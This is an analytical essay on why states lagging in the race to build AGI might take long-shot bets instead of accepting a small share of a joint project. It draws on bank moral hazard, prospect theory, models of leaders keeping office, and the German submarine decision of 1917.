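# Gambling for Resurrection by Lagging States in AI Competition

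## What is gambling for resurrection, and what choice does it pose in AI?

Gambling for resurrection means taking a high-variance bet, one whose possible results spread widely around their average, because the safe course means near-certain loss for the decision-maker. The bet often has a worse average result than the safe course. Economists used the phrase for failing banks that took on more risk when prudence seemed to call for less, and political scientists later applied it to leaders at war. It is also relevant to the competition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A state that is behind may one day have to choose between a small promised share of a joint project and a long-shot attempt to build AGI first on its own. If its position resembles a failing bank's, it might choose the long shot even if the share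 is worth more on average.

### The failing bank

Suppose a bank owes its depositors 100 and holds assets worth 95. If it keeps the assets somewhere safe, the depositors get 95 and the owners get nothing. The bank could instead make a bet with a 20% chance of turning the assets into 150 and an 80% chance of turning them into 50. The average result is 0.2 × 150 + 0.8 × 50 = 70, which is 25 worse than doing nothing, so anyone who owned the assets free of debt would turn the bet down. But the bank's owners would keep 50 after paying the depositors if the bet succeeded, and if it failed they would get nothing, the same as if they hadn't bet. The bet is therefore worth 0.2 × 50 = 10 to them.

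| | Bank's assets | Depositors get | Owners get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe course | 95 | 95 | 0 |
| Bet succeeds (20%) | 150 | 100 | 50 |
| Bet fails (80%) | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Bet, on average | 70 | 60 | 10 |

The depositors lose 35 on average, of which 10 goes to the owners and the other 25 is lost entirely. Deposit insurance moves the depositors' loss to the insurer, and to taxpayers if the insurer runs out of money. This protection gives depositors little reason to monitor the bank.

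Something close to this happened to American thrifts in the 1980s. Thrifts (savings and loan associations) took in savings deposits and lent the money for long terms, so the surge in interest rates between 1979 and 1981 wiped out the industry's net worth at market prices. Romer and Weingast (1991), in *Political Foundations of the Thrift Debacle*, report that 85% of the roughly 3,750 federally insured thrifts had negative earnings in 1981. Regulators closed or merged some of the worst cases but let many insolvent thrifts stay open. The owners of those thrifts had little left to lose, would keep the winnings if a risky investment paid off, and could leave further losses to the federal insurer. The estimated amount the insurer would need grew from about $15 billion in late 1985 to $50 billion in 1987 and $200 billion in 1989. Romer and Weingast already treat "gambling for resurrection" as a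 familiar label, and they think such gambling may explain much of that growth.

They blame Congress above all for letting it go on, because it withheld the money regulators needed to close insolvent thrifts and intervened against tougher enforcement. Kane (1989), in *How Incentive-Incompatible Deposit-Insurance Funds Fail*, describes a smaller case in Ohio. State examiners spotted bad lending at Home State Savings Bank in 1980, while the losses were still small, but one superintendent after another put off acting, and the bank failed in 1985 with losses of $145 million from that lending. In a way, the officials were gambling too, because admitting the insolvency would have hurt them at once, while waiting left a chance that the problem would go away or pass to a successor. States have no regulator, so any restraint on a gambling state has to come from rivals, allies or its own institutions.

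The logic of gambling for resurrection is better established than how often real banks do it. Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2019), in *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?*, describe the idea that distressed banks gamble this way as a commonly held view in banking research, and set out to question it. More recent evidence is suggestive at best. Granja, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Book Value Risk Management of Banks*, found that when interest rates rose sharply in 2022, the riskier American banks cut back their hedges, the contracts that protect a bank against such a rise. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed the following year, had hedged about 12% of its securities at the end of 2021 and only 0.4% a year later. This looks like a bet that rates would soon fall, but selling a hedge that has gained value also brings in an immediate profit, and the accounts don't show the motive.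 Granja and colleagues only "speculate" that some of these banks were gambling for resurrection.

### What the gamble needs

The bank example has three features: the safe option already means a loss, the decision-maker's losses are limited, and the bet's possible outcomes vary widely. Changing the numbers shows that each feature matters.

If the bank holds 120 instead of 95, playing safe leaves the owners 20, while the same bet is still worth only 10 to them, so they refuse it. They are indifferent when the bank holds 110. A bank with assets between 100 and 110 is solvent, but its owners would still gamble because playing safe would leave them less than 10.

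Next, suppose the owners have to cover every shortfall themselves. The safe course now costs them 5 and the bet costs them 30 on average, so they choose the safe course even in insolvency.

Finally, if the average stays at 70 but the spread narrows, so that the bet pays 60 or 80 with equal chances, neither result covers the debt of 100. The owners get nothing either way, so they have no reason to take the bet. A bad bet attracts them only if its best result would pay more than the debt.

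*Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, 2000) puts the same structure into a general model. A bank can buy a prudent asset that returns α, or a gambling asset that returns γ with probability θ and β otherwise. The prudent asset has a higher expected return, α > θγ + (1 − θ)β, but the gambling asset returns more if it succeeds, γ > α. If the gamble fails, the bank also loses its franchise value, the profits it would have earned by staying in business. Competition lowers those profits, and with enough competition even a solvent bank prefers to gamble. The model's remedy is to give the bank more to lose, by making its owners put in more of their own capital or by making its future more profitable.

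That result applies to states better than the simple story of the insolvent bank does, because hardly any state behind in AI would be left with nothing if it played safe. The more realistic worry is that its prospects without AGI look poor. A share in a joint project would then work like franchise value, which the state forfeits if it gambles and fails, and the question is how large that share has to be to deter the gamble.

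### From banks to states losing ground

Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, applied the idea to war. A head of state who knows more than the citizens takes roughly the place of the bank's owners. Related work deals with whole states that expect to grow weaker. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, treats preventive war, which a state starts now to avoid a worse position later, as one kind of commitment problem. In a commitment problem, a deal that would suit both sides fails because one side will later gain by breaking it. A rising state would rather make concessions to a declining one than fight it while still weak. But many of those concessions would come later, when the rising state will be strong enough to withhold them. If the shift in power is large and fast, the declining state cannot believe the promise and may fight while it still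 has a chance.

The declining state's choice to fight in Powell's account differs from gambling for resurrection, though people often group the two together. In the bank example, the gamble is bad for everyone taken together, and the bank takes it because others bear the losses if it fails. Fighting may be the declining state's better option even if it bears all the war's losses itself, because the peaceful offer is worth little once power has shifted.

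So when somebody remarks that a losing state will "roll the dice", they could be making any of three claims:

- **The state gains from the gamble.** Counting everything its people stand to win and lose, the long shot beats the safe course. This can hold with no conflict of interest inside the country and no error of judgment.
- **The leader gains from the gamble.** The country would do better to play safe, but a leader who will lose office either way has little to fear from failure and a great deal to gain from success. This is the closest match to the bank.
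- **The leader misjudges the odds.** The gamble is bad for both country and leader, who takes it because the chance of success looks higher than it is, or the safe course looks worse.

A study can support one of these claims without bearing on the others. Evidence that leaders in danger of losing office start more wars would support the claim about leaders, but it would not show that their countries were right to fight. The remedies also differ. A bigger share in a joint project directly addresses the motive of a state that has weighed its interests correctly. It might do little to sway a leader who will be out of power before the benefits arrive, or one who is sure of winning alone. Karl Mueller argues in a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, that stability depends on what decision-makers believe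 about AGI, whatever the technology can really do. A mistaken belief that a rival is about to gain a disarming advantage could be enough to set off an attack.

### A small chance alone or a small share together

A state lagging in AI can choose between a small chance of reaching AGI first on its own and a small but promised share of what a group of states builds together.

A laggard is a state behind the leader in AI capability, whether or not its wider power is declining. Theories of preventive war, by contrast, concern declining powers. China trails the United States in AI, but that does not make it a declining power, and a country could lead in AI while losing ground in everything else. A laggard starts to reason like a declining power once it believes that a rival's AGI will turn a lead in AI into a lead in wealth and military power. A government that expects AI to spread like earlier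 software has much less reason to feel cornered.

A joint project is a single effort to build AGI that several states fund and govern together. The coalition share is the part of the project's benefits that a member is promised. A state's outside option is what it can expect if it leaves the project or refuses to join. Outside the project, it could run a solo program, which is its own attempt to reach AGI first, or it could build nothing.

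No joint project of this kind exists, but some proposals are fairly concrete. *An international project to develop AGI*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a project whose members would invest money in return for equity. They would also agree to ban all frontier training runs outside the project, so joining would rule out a solo program. Votes would be allocated by equity, and the United States would hold 52% of them, enough to make most decisions alone because these need only a simple majority. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. Non-members in good standing would receive some equity and other benefits, while countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

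A small member of such a project would hold a claim on income but have little say in most decisions, so it would value its share only as far as it trusts the larger members. A state that refuses to join and races instead could lose access to trade as well as its share. This weakens the comparison with the bank, whose owners had nothing more to lose. However, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, point out that losing control of a very powerful AI system would threaten its developer and its rivals alike. A laggard that raises this risk would bear only part of the harm itself, somewhat as a failing bank leaves some of its losses to its insurer.

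A joint project need not include the leader. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) is a plan for states behind the United States and China to pool data, computing infrastructure and research. Such a project might never catch up, so joining it would be closer to a shared gamble with poor odds than to a safe investment. The contrast between a gamble and a guarantee applies only when the coalition is likely to succeed.

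A laggard has other ways to gamble besides a solo program. It could skimp on safety, accepting a higher chance of disaster in exchange for speed, which Roussel and colleagues see as a particular temptation for laggards. It could stake its effort on an unorthodox technical route, much as the *Blueprint* recommends bets on promising areas that don't depend on matching the leaders' scale. It could try to slow the leader through cyberattacks or other sabotage that is hard to trace. Or it could go to war before the leader's advantage becomes decisive. A state can combine these gambles, and most would also be available to a state that had joined a coalition and regretted it.

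No published study appears to directly test the choice between a solo program and a coalition share, though *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) remarks that two nations that cannot agree on what a jointly owned AI system should do may prefer to build one each. The closest formal work addresses somewhat different questions. Roussel and colleagues model a frontrunner and a laggard, but their states choose whether to race or pause, with no coalition share on offer. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), rivals race toward AGI even though they expect to be worse off on balance, but their payoffs are symmetric, so neither is a laggard in the relevant sense. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers whether a state would enter an agreement at all. There, the leader is the reluctant party, though it might join even with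 an 80% chance of winning outside the agreement, and the laggard could offer concessions to bring it in.

These are all models or arguments, and none measures how a trailing government would weigh the two options. The answer has to come from indirect evidence: the arithmetic of the choice, what leaders stand to gain, how states behaved when they fell behind in earlier technologies, and how people take risks when they are losing a contest.

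## When does a long shot beat a certain small share?

For a state that cares only about its average payoff, the answer is a single fraction. Reaching AGI first has a value of 1, and everything else is measured relative to that. The solo program succeeds with probability p and costs an extra c. If it fails, the state ends up with r, perhaps as a paying customer of the winner. The coalition share is s.

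Going alone brings 1 with probability p and r with probability 1 − p, and it costs c either way. On average it is worth p + (1 − p)r − c, while joining is worth s. The two are equal at the break-even probability:

p* = (s + c − r) / (1 − r)

Suppose the share is worth 0.05, failure leaves the state with 0.02, and the program costs an extra 0.01. Then p* is 0.04/0.98, or about 4.1%. A state with a better chance than that does better on average by going it alone, so desperation isn't needed to explain its choice. A state is gambling for resurrection in the bank's sense only if it takes the long shot when its chance is below p*, where the long shot is worth less than the share.

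Around these values, each extra percentage point of share raises p* by about one point, and so does each point taken off r. If other countries made failure much worse for the state, lowering r to −0.10, it would need a 14.5% chance of success. If failure still left it with 0.06, p* would be zero and the state would lose nothing by trying.

The share s is measured as a fraction of what winning alone would be worth to the state, so it may differ from the state's percentage stake in the joint project. If pooling resources made the project worth twice as much as a solo victory, a 5% stake would give an s of 0.10. If the state valued dominance for its own sake, the same stake would give an s below 0.05.

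A 5% share may be too high an estimate. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives the United States 52% of the equity and the eight other founding members 15% together, or a little under 2% each. Another 10% goes to all countries in good standing, half split equally and half by population, so a country with a sixth of the eligible population would get less than 1%. With a share of 1.9% and the other numbers as before, p* falls to about 0.9%. Forethought's plan to shut countries out of AI-related trade if they keep training frontier models would raise p*, to about 2.9% if it brought r down to zero.

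The appendix to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* applies similar reasoning to two equal powers that already have an agreement. It values the agreement at 1, winning at 1.5 and losing at 0, and assumes a 10% chance that an unrestricted race ends in a catastrophe for both. Breaking the agreement is then worthwhile only for a state with at least a 74% chance of winning. For a state with a 5% share, winning is worth 20 times as much as the agreement, so the same calculation lowers the minimum chance to 5.6%. If the leader in a two-state race had an 80% chance of winning, the laggard would have 20%, more than three times what it needs, so it could have good reason to break the agreement without being desperate or confused.

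### One choice, four decision-makers

The harder case is a state whose chances really are poor. Suppose it can choose between a sure 5 and a 3% chance of 100, where a failed attempt leaves it with nothing but brings no other losses. Its choice depends on how it values results of different sizes and how it treats small chances.

A **risk-neutral** state compares 3 with 5 and takes the share. It would need a 5% chance to be indifferent.

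A **risk-averse** state gets less from each additional unit than from the one before. A common way to represent this is to value a result at its square root, so that 100 counts as 10 and 5 counts as about 2.24. The gamble is then worth 0.03 × 10 = 0.3, far less than the certain share, and the state would gamble only if its chance of winning were at least about 22%. No one knows how risk-averse states are about AGI. *International Security Applications* suggests that a state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount might value winning 2 to 10 times as much as an equal agreement, while a state content with its current position would value the two almost equally. The paper's example uses a ratio of 1.5 as a compromise.

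A state with a **survival threshold** needs some minimum and cares little about anything short of it. If every result below 10 is worthless, the sure 5 is worth nothing and any chance of 100 beats it, whether 3% or 0.03%. Raising the sure share from 5 to 9 would not change this, but raising it to 10 would give the state something to lose. If it valued results above the threshold at face value, it would then need at least a 10% chance of 100 to gamble.

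This idea comes from research on foraging. A small bird on a winter night that has just enough energy to reach morning should avoid risk, while one that will otherwise starve should take it. *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking* (De Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle, 2025) applies the idea to people near the limit of their basic needs, with a smoother threshold at x = 0. It uses the function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which climbs steeply around the threshold, plus x/50 for results above it. Below the threshold, a loss matters little and a gain may matter a lot, so the person gambles. Just above it, the person becomes very cautious.

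Because their function smooths the threshold, a sure share can beat the gamble even if it falls short of the threshold. With the function centered on 10 in the present example, the gamble is worth about 0.084 and a sure 5 only 0.007, so the state still gambles. But a sure 8 is worth about 0.12, so the state prefers it to the gamble. How close a share has to come depends on how sharp the threshold is, and no one has measured that for a state.

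De Courson and colleagues tested their model on 472 adults in France and Britain, who chose between a hypothetical 50% chance of €800 and various sure amounts. As people felt less secure, they first took fewer risks and then more, as the model predicts. The pattern did not appear when security was measured by income relative to unavoidable costs, but few participants were desperate by that measure, since income failed to cover those costs in only 1.6% of cases. If governments behave similarly, feeling insecure could matter more than being short of chips or money, but a survey of households is weak evidence about governments.

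The fourth decision-maker also favors the gamble. Its choices follow **prospect theory**, which describes how people actually choose under risk.

### How prospect theory favors the gamble

In prospect theory, people judge results as gains or losses relative to a reference point, often what they have now or what they think they are due. The version in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) has two main parts.

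The value function turns a gain or loss x into a subjective value v:

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

The exponent of 0.88 produces diminishing sensitivity, so the difference between 10 and 20 feels larger than the difference between 110 and 120. The factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion, meaning that a loss hurts a little over twice as much as an equal gain pleases.

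The weighting function turns a probability p into a decision weight w:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Here γ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. People give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. A 3% chance of a gain has a weight of about 0.101, so people treat it roughly as they would treat a 10% chance if they weighed chances accurately. They can do this even when they know the odds, as when someone pays too much for a lottery ticket they know will almost certainly lose.

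With a reference point of zero, both the share and the prize are gains. The prize has a value of 100^0.88, or about 57.5, and multiplying by 0.101 gives 5.8. The sure 5 has a value of 5^0.88, or about 4.1, so the gamble is worth more. The coalition would have to offer about 7.4 to match it. This calculation includes no losses, so fear of loss cannot explain the result.

| Decision-maker | Value of 3% chance of 100 | Value of sure 5 | Choice | Chance needed to gamble |
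|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 3 | 5 | Share | 5% |
| Risk-averse (square root) | 0.3 | 2.2 | Share | About 22% |
| Survival threshold at 10 | 3 | 0 | Gamble | Any |
| Prospect theory, reference point 0 | 5.8 | 4.1 | Gamble | About 1.6% |

The values in different rows are on different scales, so only comparisons within a row mean anything.

Suppose the state believes that its position entitles it to 20. People usually have this case in mind when they say that a losing state will take risks. The state now counts the sure 5 as a loss of 15, which has a value of −24.4. The gamble offers a 3% chance of gaining 80 and a 97% chance of losing 20. The gain has a value of 47.3 and a weight of 0.101, so it contributes about 4.8. The loss has a value of −31.4 and a weight of 0.89, so it contributes about −28.0. The gamble's total is −23.2, slightly better than −24.4, so the state narrowly prefers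 it.

This result depends on the state weighing the probabilities inaccurately, and the pain of losing alone would not produce it. If the state used the accurate weights of 3% and 97%, the gamble would be worth −29.1 and the state would take the certain share.

| Reference point | Gamble, with probability weighting | Gamble, with true probabilities | Sure 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8 | 1.7 | 4.1 |
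| 5 | −2.7 | −7.3 | 0 |
| 20 | −23.2 | −29.1 | −24.4 |

If the state uses true probabilities, it prefers the share in every row. This holds even if its reference point is 100, so that it regards anything short of total victory as a loss. Diminishing sensitivity does make people more willing to gamble over losses, because falling from 15 to 20 below the reference point feels less bad than falling the first 5. But with an exponent of 0.88, which is close to 1, this effect is too weak to make the state prefer a bet whose average is only 3.

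Loss aversion itself makes the gamble less attractive here. Failure leaves the state 20 below its reference point, while the share leaves it only 15 below, so giving losses more weight makes failure look worse relative to the share. If losses counted about three times as much as gains instead of 2.25 times, the state with a reference point of 20 would take the share.

The middle row of the table is perhaps the most useful for designing a coalition. A state that already thinks of the 5 as its own sees the gamble as a 97% chance of losing it, so it keeps the share. It may therefore be easier to keep a government that has received benefits for some years than to recruit one that is still deciding whether to join, even if the terms are identical.

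Vis and Kuijpers (2018), in *Prospect theory and foreign policy decision-making*, find that applications of the theory to foreign policy typically ignore probability weighting, and argue that this is a problem. The simple rule that people avoid risk over gains and seek it over losses predicts that a state with a reference point of zero takes the certain share. Once probability weighting is included, the theory predicts that the state takes the long shot, because the chance of winning is so small.

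Vis and Kuijpers also discuss how hard it is to set a reference point when a result has several dimensions. A coalition share could be a gain in income and a loss in rank at the same time. Whether the first, second or third row applies then depends on whether a government focuses on income or rank. An observer who can choose the reference point after the decision can explain almost any choice.

### Does the winner take everything?

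The example uses the starkest version of the race, in which the winner gets 100 and a failed challenger gets nothing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the underlying belief that the first state to build AI far beyond human ability might be able to dominate all the others. But it also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against such a system, and other writers who expect espionage to make any lead short-lived.

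Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that dominance may require a wide lead. If AI improves in many small steps, a state at step 30 might overpower one at step 15 but not one at step 29. Competitors can also stay close by stealing the leader's model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work), training their own systems on its outputs, or sabotaging the leader's data centers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't regard these points as conclusive, since better security or a sudden acceleration in AI progress might still open a wide gap. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, likewise include, among many possible futures, one in which competitors soon catch up and governments cope with AGI without much difficulty.

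The effect on the break-even probability depends on who benefits when AGI spreads. Suppose every state receives r whether or not it joined the project, and members receive an extra 0.05. Then s is r + 0.05, and the formula becomes (0.05 + c)/(1 − r). With c at 0.01, p* is 6% if nothing spreads, 7.5% if everyone receives a fifth of the prize, and 12% if everyone receives half. p* rises with r because a state gains less from coming first when it would receive r anyway.

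Theft works differently because a state outside the project could build on a stolen model, while a member that had agreed to stop its own frontier training could not. Theft therefore raises r only for outsiders, which lowers p*. Weak security at the leading laboratories could make lagging states less willing to accept a small share, even though it also makes a decisive lead less likely.

Governments may still believe the stark version. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than lag behind a rival. The shared danger of unsafe AI complicates the calculation for everyone, but in the simplest case it makes gambling less attractive because the winner is less likely to enjoy the prize.

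### How small a share is too small?

The survival threshold gives the most extreme answer of the four, so it matters a lot whether a real share could fall below such a threshold. This seems unlikely if the threshold is a standard of living. If AGI eventually made the world economy ten times as large and a member received 5% of it, that member's income would equal half of what the world produces today. Even a much smaller share of a much smaller boom could leave a country richer than it has ever been.

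Security is different because it depends on what others have. A state with 5% may be rich and still unable to defend itself against a state with 52%. Forethought expects that countries that knew AGI was close would also know they risked "total disempowerment" if others reached it first. For a government that thinks this way, 5% and 8% of the equity may be equally useless, as in the example where raising the share from 5 to 9 changed nothing.

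Protection could lift such a state over its threshold, and Forethought's proposal includes some. Countries in good standing, including those that never join, would receive commitments that others will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The leaders of every founding member would also have access to switches that shut down the project's data centers. A founder with a 2% stake and a working switch might be safer than one with 10% and no switch. These protections depend on the larger members keeping their promises, which a small member has reason to doubt.

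A threshold can also favor caution, because a state that is behind in AI isn't necessarily below it. If a state is secure today but a failed solo program would end that security by provoking sanctions or a preemptive attack, the state has reason to avoid the gamble, like the bird with just enough energy for the night.

### From laboratory bets to states

The prospect-theory result depends on parameters that Tversky and Kahneman estimated from the choices of 25 graduate students, using the median for the group. The students chose between sure amounts and gambles of up to $400, but received a flat $25 whatever they chose. Twenty-two of the 25 showed the full pattern, seeking risk when gains were unlikely or losses were likely, and avoiding it when gains were likely or losses were unlikely.

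A 3% chance also lies just outside the 5% to 95% range where Tversky and Kahneman say the weighting function works well. They warn that people may greatly overweight very small probabilities or neglect them altogether. The raw answers on either side of 3% point to overweighting. The median student valued a 1% chance of $200 at $10, five times its average payoff, and a 5% chance of $100 at $14, nearly three times. But a government that treated a 3% chance as zero would take the certain share, so the theory allows either choice at 3%.

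Higher stakes don't seem to remove the effect, though the evidence involves a few months' income, which is far less than a country's future. Tversky and Kahneman cite an experiment by Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata with students in Beijing, some of whom earned about three times their normal monthly income in one session. Even at the highest stakes, the students valued a 5% chance of winning at about three times its average payoff. This figure is probably somewhat inflated because the students named selling prices, which tend to be higher than the values implied by people's choices between options.

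Politicians may not differ much from students in this respect. In *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?*, Linde and Vis found that Dutch members of parliament departed from standard theory in the direction prospect theory predicts, though by somewhat less than other people. A smaller distortion would matter if the reference point is 20, where the gamble wins by only 1.2 points. It would matter less if the reference point is zero, where the weight on the 3% chance could fall from 0.101 to about 0.072 before the state switched to the certain share.

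The students in the laboratory also read the odds on a screen, whereas any government would have to estimate its chance of reaching AGI first. It would rely on advice from its own scientists, companies and generals, some of whom would receive the money if the program went ahead. If these advisers persuaded it that a 3% chance was really 6%, even a risk-neutral state would turn down the sure 5.

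## Why might a leader gamble when the country should not?

The break-even probability reflects what a country stands to win or lose, but leaders make the choice, and they also care about staying in office. Political scientists have used this motive to explain why governments keep fighting wars they are losing. The explanation carries over to AI only if falling behind endangers a leader the way losing a war does.

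### Judging leaders by results

In Downs and Rocke's model, citizens know too little to tell whether starting a war was sensible, so they judge the leader by how the war ends. They remove leaders who lose, which discourages reckless wars.

The same rule does harm once a war is going badly. Suppose a country can settle and lose 10, or fight on with a 20% chance of gaining 10 and an 80% chance of losing 30. Fighting on loses 22 on average, so citizens who knew the odds would settle. But they don't know the odds, and they would treat a settlement as a defeat and remove the leader. A leader who cares only about office therefore fights on, because settling means certain removal and fighting gives a 20% chance of staying in office.

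A rule strict enough to deter reckless leaders can also make good leaders timid. An intervention with a 60% chance of benefiting the country by 20 units and a 40% chance of harming it by 10 is worth 8 on average, but a leader who would lose office if it failed is safer doing nothing. Citizens could also punish inaction, but if they judge by results, they will sometimes remove a leader who made the best possible decision and was unlucky.

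Voters may have no better rule than removing leaders after a defeat. Myerson (2021), in *Game Theory and the First World War*, notes that Downs and Rocke showed how this rule could be optimal for voters who know less than their leaders. Promising to spare a leader who inherited a bad position wouldn't help much, because voters would have no reason to keep the promise after a defeat.

If this logic holds for AI, it applies more clearly to a solo program that is already failing than to one that a leader has yet to start. Abandoning the program to join a coalition would mean admitting failure, while continuing would leave some hope of success. The leader who launched the program would have the most to fear from that admission. *Peace at What Price?* (2015) argues that leaders whom the public can link to the decision to enter a war are much more likely to be punished for failing to win it than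 leaders who inherited it. By the same reasoning, a state might be easiest to recruit into a coalition before it starts a national program, or just after a change of government.

### When a small defeat costs as much as a large one

Losing office means retirement for some leaders and prison, exile or death for others. In *War and Punishment*, Goemans (2000) argues that this difference helps explain which governments keep fighting wars they are losing. Democracies tend to withdraw from wars they aren't winning to appease the public. Dictators also prefer to stop, since a worse defeat could let their internal enemies overthrow them. The exception is mixed regimes, in which several groups compete for power but much of the population is excluded. Their rulers cannot suppress opponents as thoroughly as a dictator can, or retire as safely as an elected leader. A moderate defeat may bring them the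 same punishment as a disastrous one, so they risk little by fighting on.

In a made-up example, the chance of victory is still 20%, and the leader values staying in office at 1, losing office safely at 0, and losing office along with freedom or life at −1.

| Leader | After a settlement | After a disaster | Fighting on, on average | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about office | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | Fight on |
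| Democratic, fears a disaster more | 0 | −1 | −0.6 | Settle |
| Dictator who can survive a moderate defeat | 1 | −1 | −0.6 | Settle |
| Ruler of a mixed regime | −1 | −1 | −0.6 | Fight on |

The top two rows show that democratic leaders may gamble too, unless a disaster would bring them something worse than leaving office. The bottom row suggests that the ruler of the mixed regime would have less reason to gamble if he or she could retire safely after settling, because settling would then be worth 0 instead of −1.

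*Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* (Debs and Goemans, 2010) develops this into a broader theory. Leaders can make more concessions when their hold on office depends less on the outcome of a conflict and when losing office has milder consequences. Both conditions tend to be truer of democratic leaders, so they should find it easier to avoid war, especially with one another.

Insecure leaders don't necessarily gamble. *Peace through Insecurity* (Chiozza and Goemans 2003) found that, from 1919 to 1992, leaders at greater risk of losing office were less likely to start international crises. That finding is about starting conflicts rather than continuing them, so it doesn't refute Downs and Rocke. But it counts against the idea that an unpopular leader of a lagging state will launch a solo program out of desperation.

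### A leader who needs half the votes

In Downs and Rocke's account, the trouble comes from citizens knowing too little. Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, show that leaders can have reason to gamble even when everyone is fully informed. Two countries are in a dispute, and x is the share that one of them gets, from 0 to 1. Its leader needs the support of more than half of a group of n people. Each of them supports the leader with probability s(x), which rises with x. The leader's chance of staying in office is then roughly:

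u(x) = Φ[√n × (s(x) − 1/2)]

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the number in brackets into a probability. With 200 people and s(x) = x, a share of 0.4 gives the leader about an 8% chance of survival, 0.5 gives 50%, and 0.6 gives 92%. These chances follow an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle.

A leader who expects the country to get a share of 0.4 would much rather have an even chance of 0.2 or 0.6, which has the same average but raises the leader's chance of staying in office to 46%. A gamble with a 20% chance of 0.6 and an 80% chance of 0.1 would still raise it to 18%, although it would cut the country's average share in half. A leader who already expects 0.6 has good reason to avoid risk. Prospect theory also predicts that people who are losing will take risks, but a leader who is behind and whose job depends on reaching a threshold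 has reason to gamble even without a psychological bias.

The opponent could prevent the gamble by offering the losing leader enough to stay in office. In the model, the opponent needs half of whatever is in dispute, and the losing leader needs a share of 1/(2α), where α is higher if that leader's supporters are easier to satisfy. If α is above 1, the two minimums add up to less than the whole, so some division keeps both leaders in office. Goemans and Fey prove that the two sides then settle if the group of supporters is large enough. If α is below 1, no division satisfies both leaders, and the opponent would rather let the losing leader gamble than concede enough to prevent it.

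This condition might be easier to meet in AI competition than in a territorial dispute, because a joint project could create more wealth for its members to divide. But if supporters care mainly about military rank, one country's gain is another's loss, and there may be no agreement that meets every leader's minimum.

### Germany's submarine gamble

Goemans and Fey illustrate their model with Germany's decision in January 1917 to begin unrestricted submarine warfare, in which submarines attacked merchant ships, including neutral ones, without warning. By late 1916 Germany's leaders expected to lose a long war and believed they couldn't survive a modest peace. Before the war the Socialists had become the largest party in parliament. The landowners, industrialists and officers who dominated the state refused to share power with them and hoped to reward the public with the spoils of war instead.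 Conquered land would go to German settlers, and payments from defeated enemies would keep taxes down. Many feared that a peace without these gains would bring down the monarchy.

British leaders had more room to compromise at home. They could reward workers with political reform, and in 1918 they more than doubled the electorate. They were also confident of eventual victory. In December 1916 the new prime minister, David Lloyd George, demanded full restitution and reparations. British leaders knew that Germany would refuse and might respond with its submarines. In the model's terms, α was below 1, and Britain preferred that risk to what it would have to give up in a settlement.

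Germany's submarines might force Britain to negotiate by sinking the ships it depended on. But they would probably also bring the United States into the war, and if Britain held out until American forces arrived, Germany would face a much worse defeat. Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg had long opposed the campaign as an all-or-nothing gamble. When he asked what would happen if the admirals were wrong, the Admiralty replied that without the campaign, exhaustion would force Germany to beg for peace by autumn. The day before the decision, Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg noted after a meeting of military leaders, "We count upon war with America." The campaign began on 1 February, and on 2 April President Woodrow Wilson asked Congress to declare war.

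Other historians explain the same decision differently. Myerson reports that Roger Ransom largely blames German leaders' overconfidence in the submarines. Scott Wolford suggests that Germany could reasonably have expected the United States to join the war whatever the submarines did. Britain and France had borrowed heavily from Americans, who would want to prevent a German victory that could make the loans uncollectible. If Wolford is right, the gamble did Germany less harm than it seems, and might even have been defensible for the country as a whole.

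Goemans and Fey have good evidence that the German elite connected victory with its own survival. They also argue that Germany didn't gamble because it distrusted its enemies to keep a peace deal, since Germany was willing to restore Belgium under certain conditions even though this would make Germany harder to defend. But several of their key quotations come from memoirs that participants published after the defeat, when they had reputations to protect. Goemans and Fey also picked the case deliberately and acknowledge that it can't replace a test across many wars.

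### Would voters accept a small share?

A survey experiment gives more direct evidence on how the size of a country's share affects its leader's popularity. Gottfried and Trager (*A Preference for War*, 2016) asked 2,500 American adults about a dispute between the United States and Russia over a resource-rich part of the Arctic. Some participants read that the two countries had divided the area peacefully, with the American share set at random between 0% and 100% in steps of 10 points. Others read that the countries had fought, that about 1,500 service members had died on each side, and that one country had taken the whole area. The experiment also varied whether the Russian leader's language was moderate or threatening, which made 26 groups in all. All participants said whether they approved of how the president had handled the situation.

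Approval was 29% when the United States got nothing, rose to 80% when it got half, and fell to 66% when it got everything. A 10% share was about as unpopular as no share, and most of the rise, 29 points, came between 40% and 50%. A president who wants approval therefore has reason to take risks when offered less than half.

Suppose a president can accept a 10% share or take a gamble with a 20% chance of getting half and an 80% chance of getting nothing. The average share is the same, but the president's expected approval is about 39% with the gamble and about 29% with the guaranteed share.

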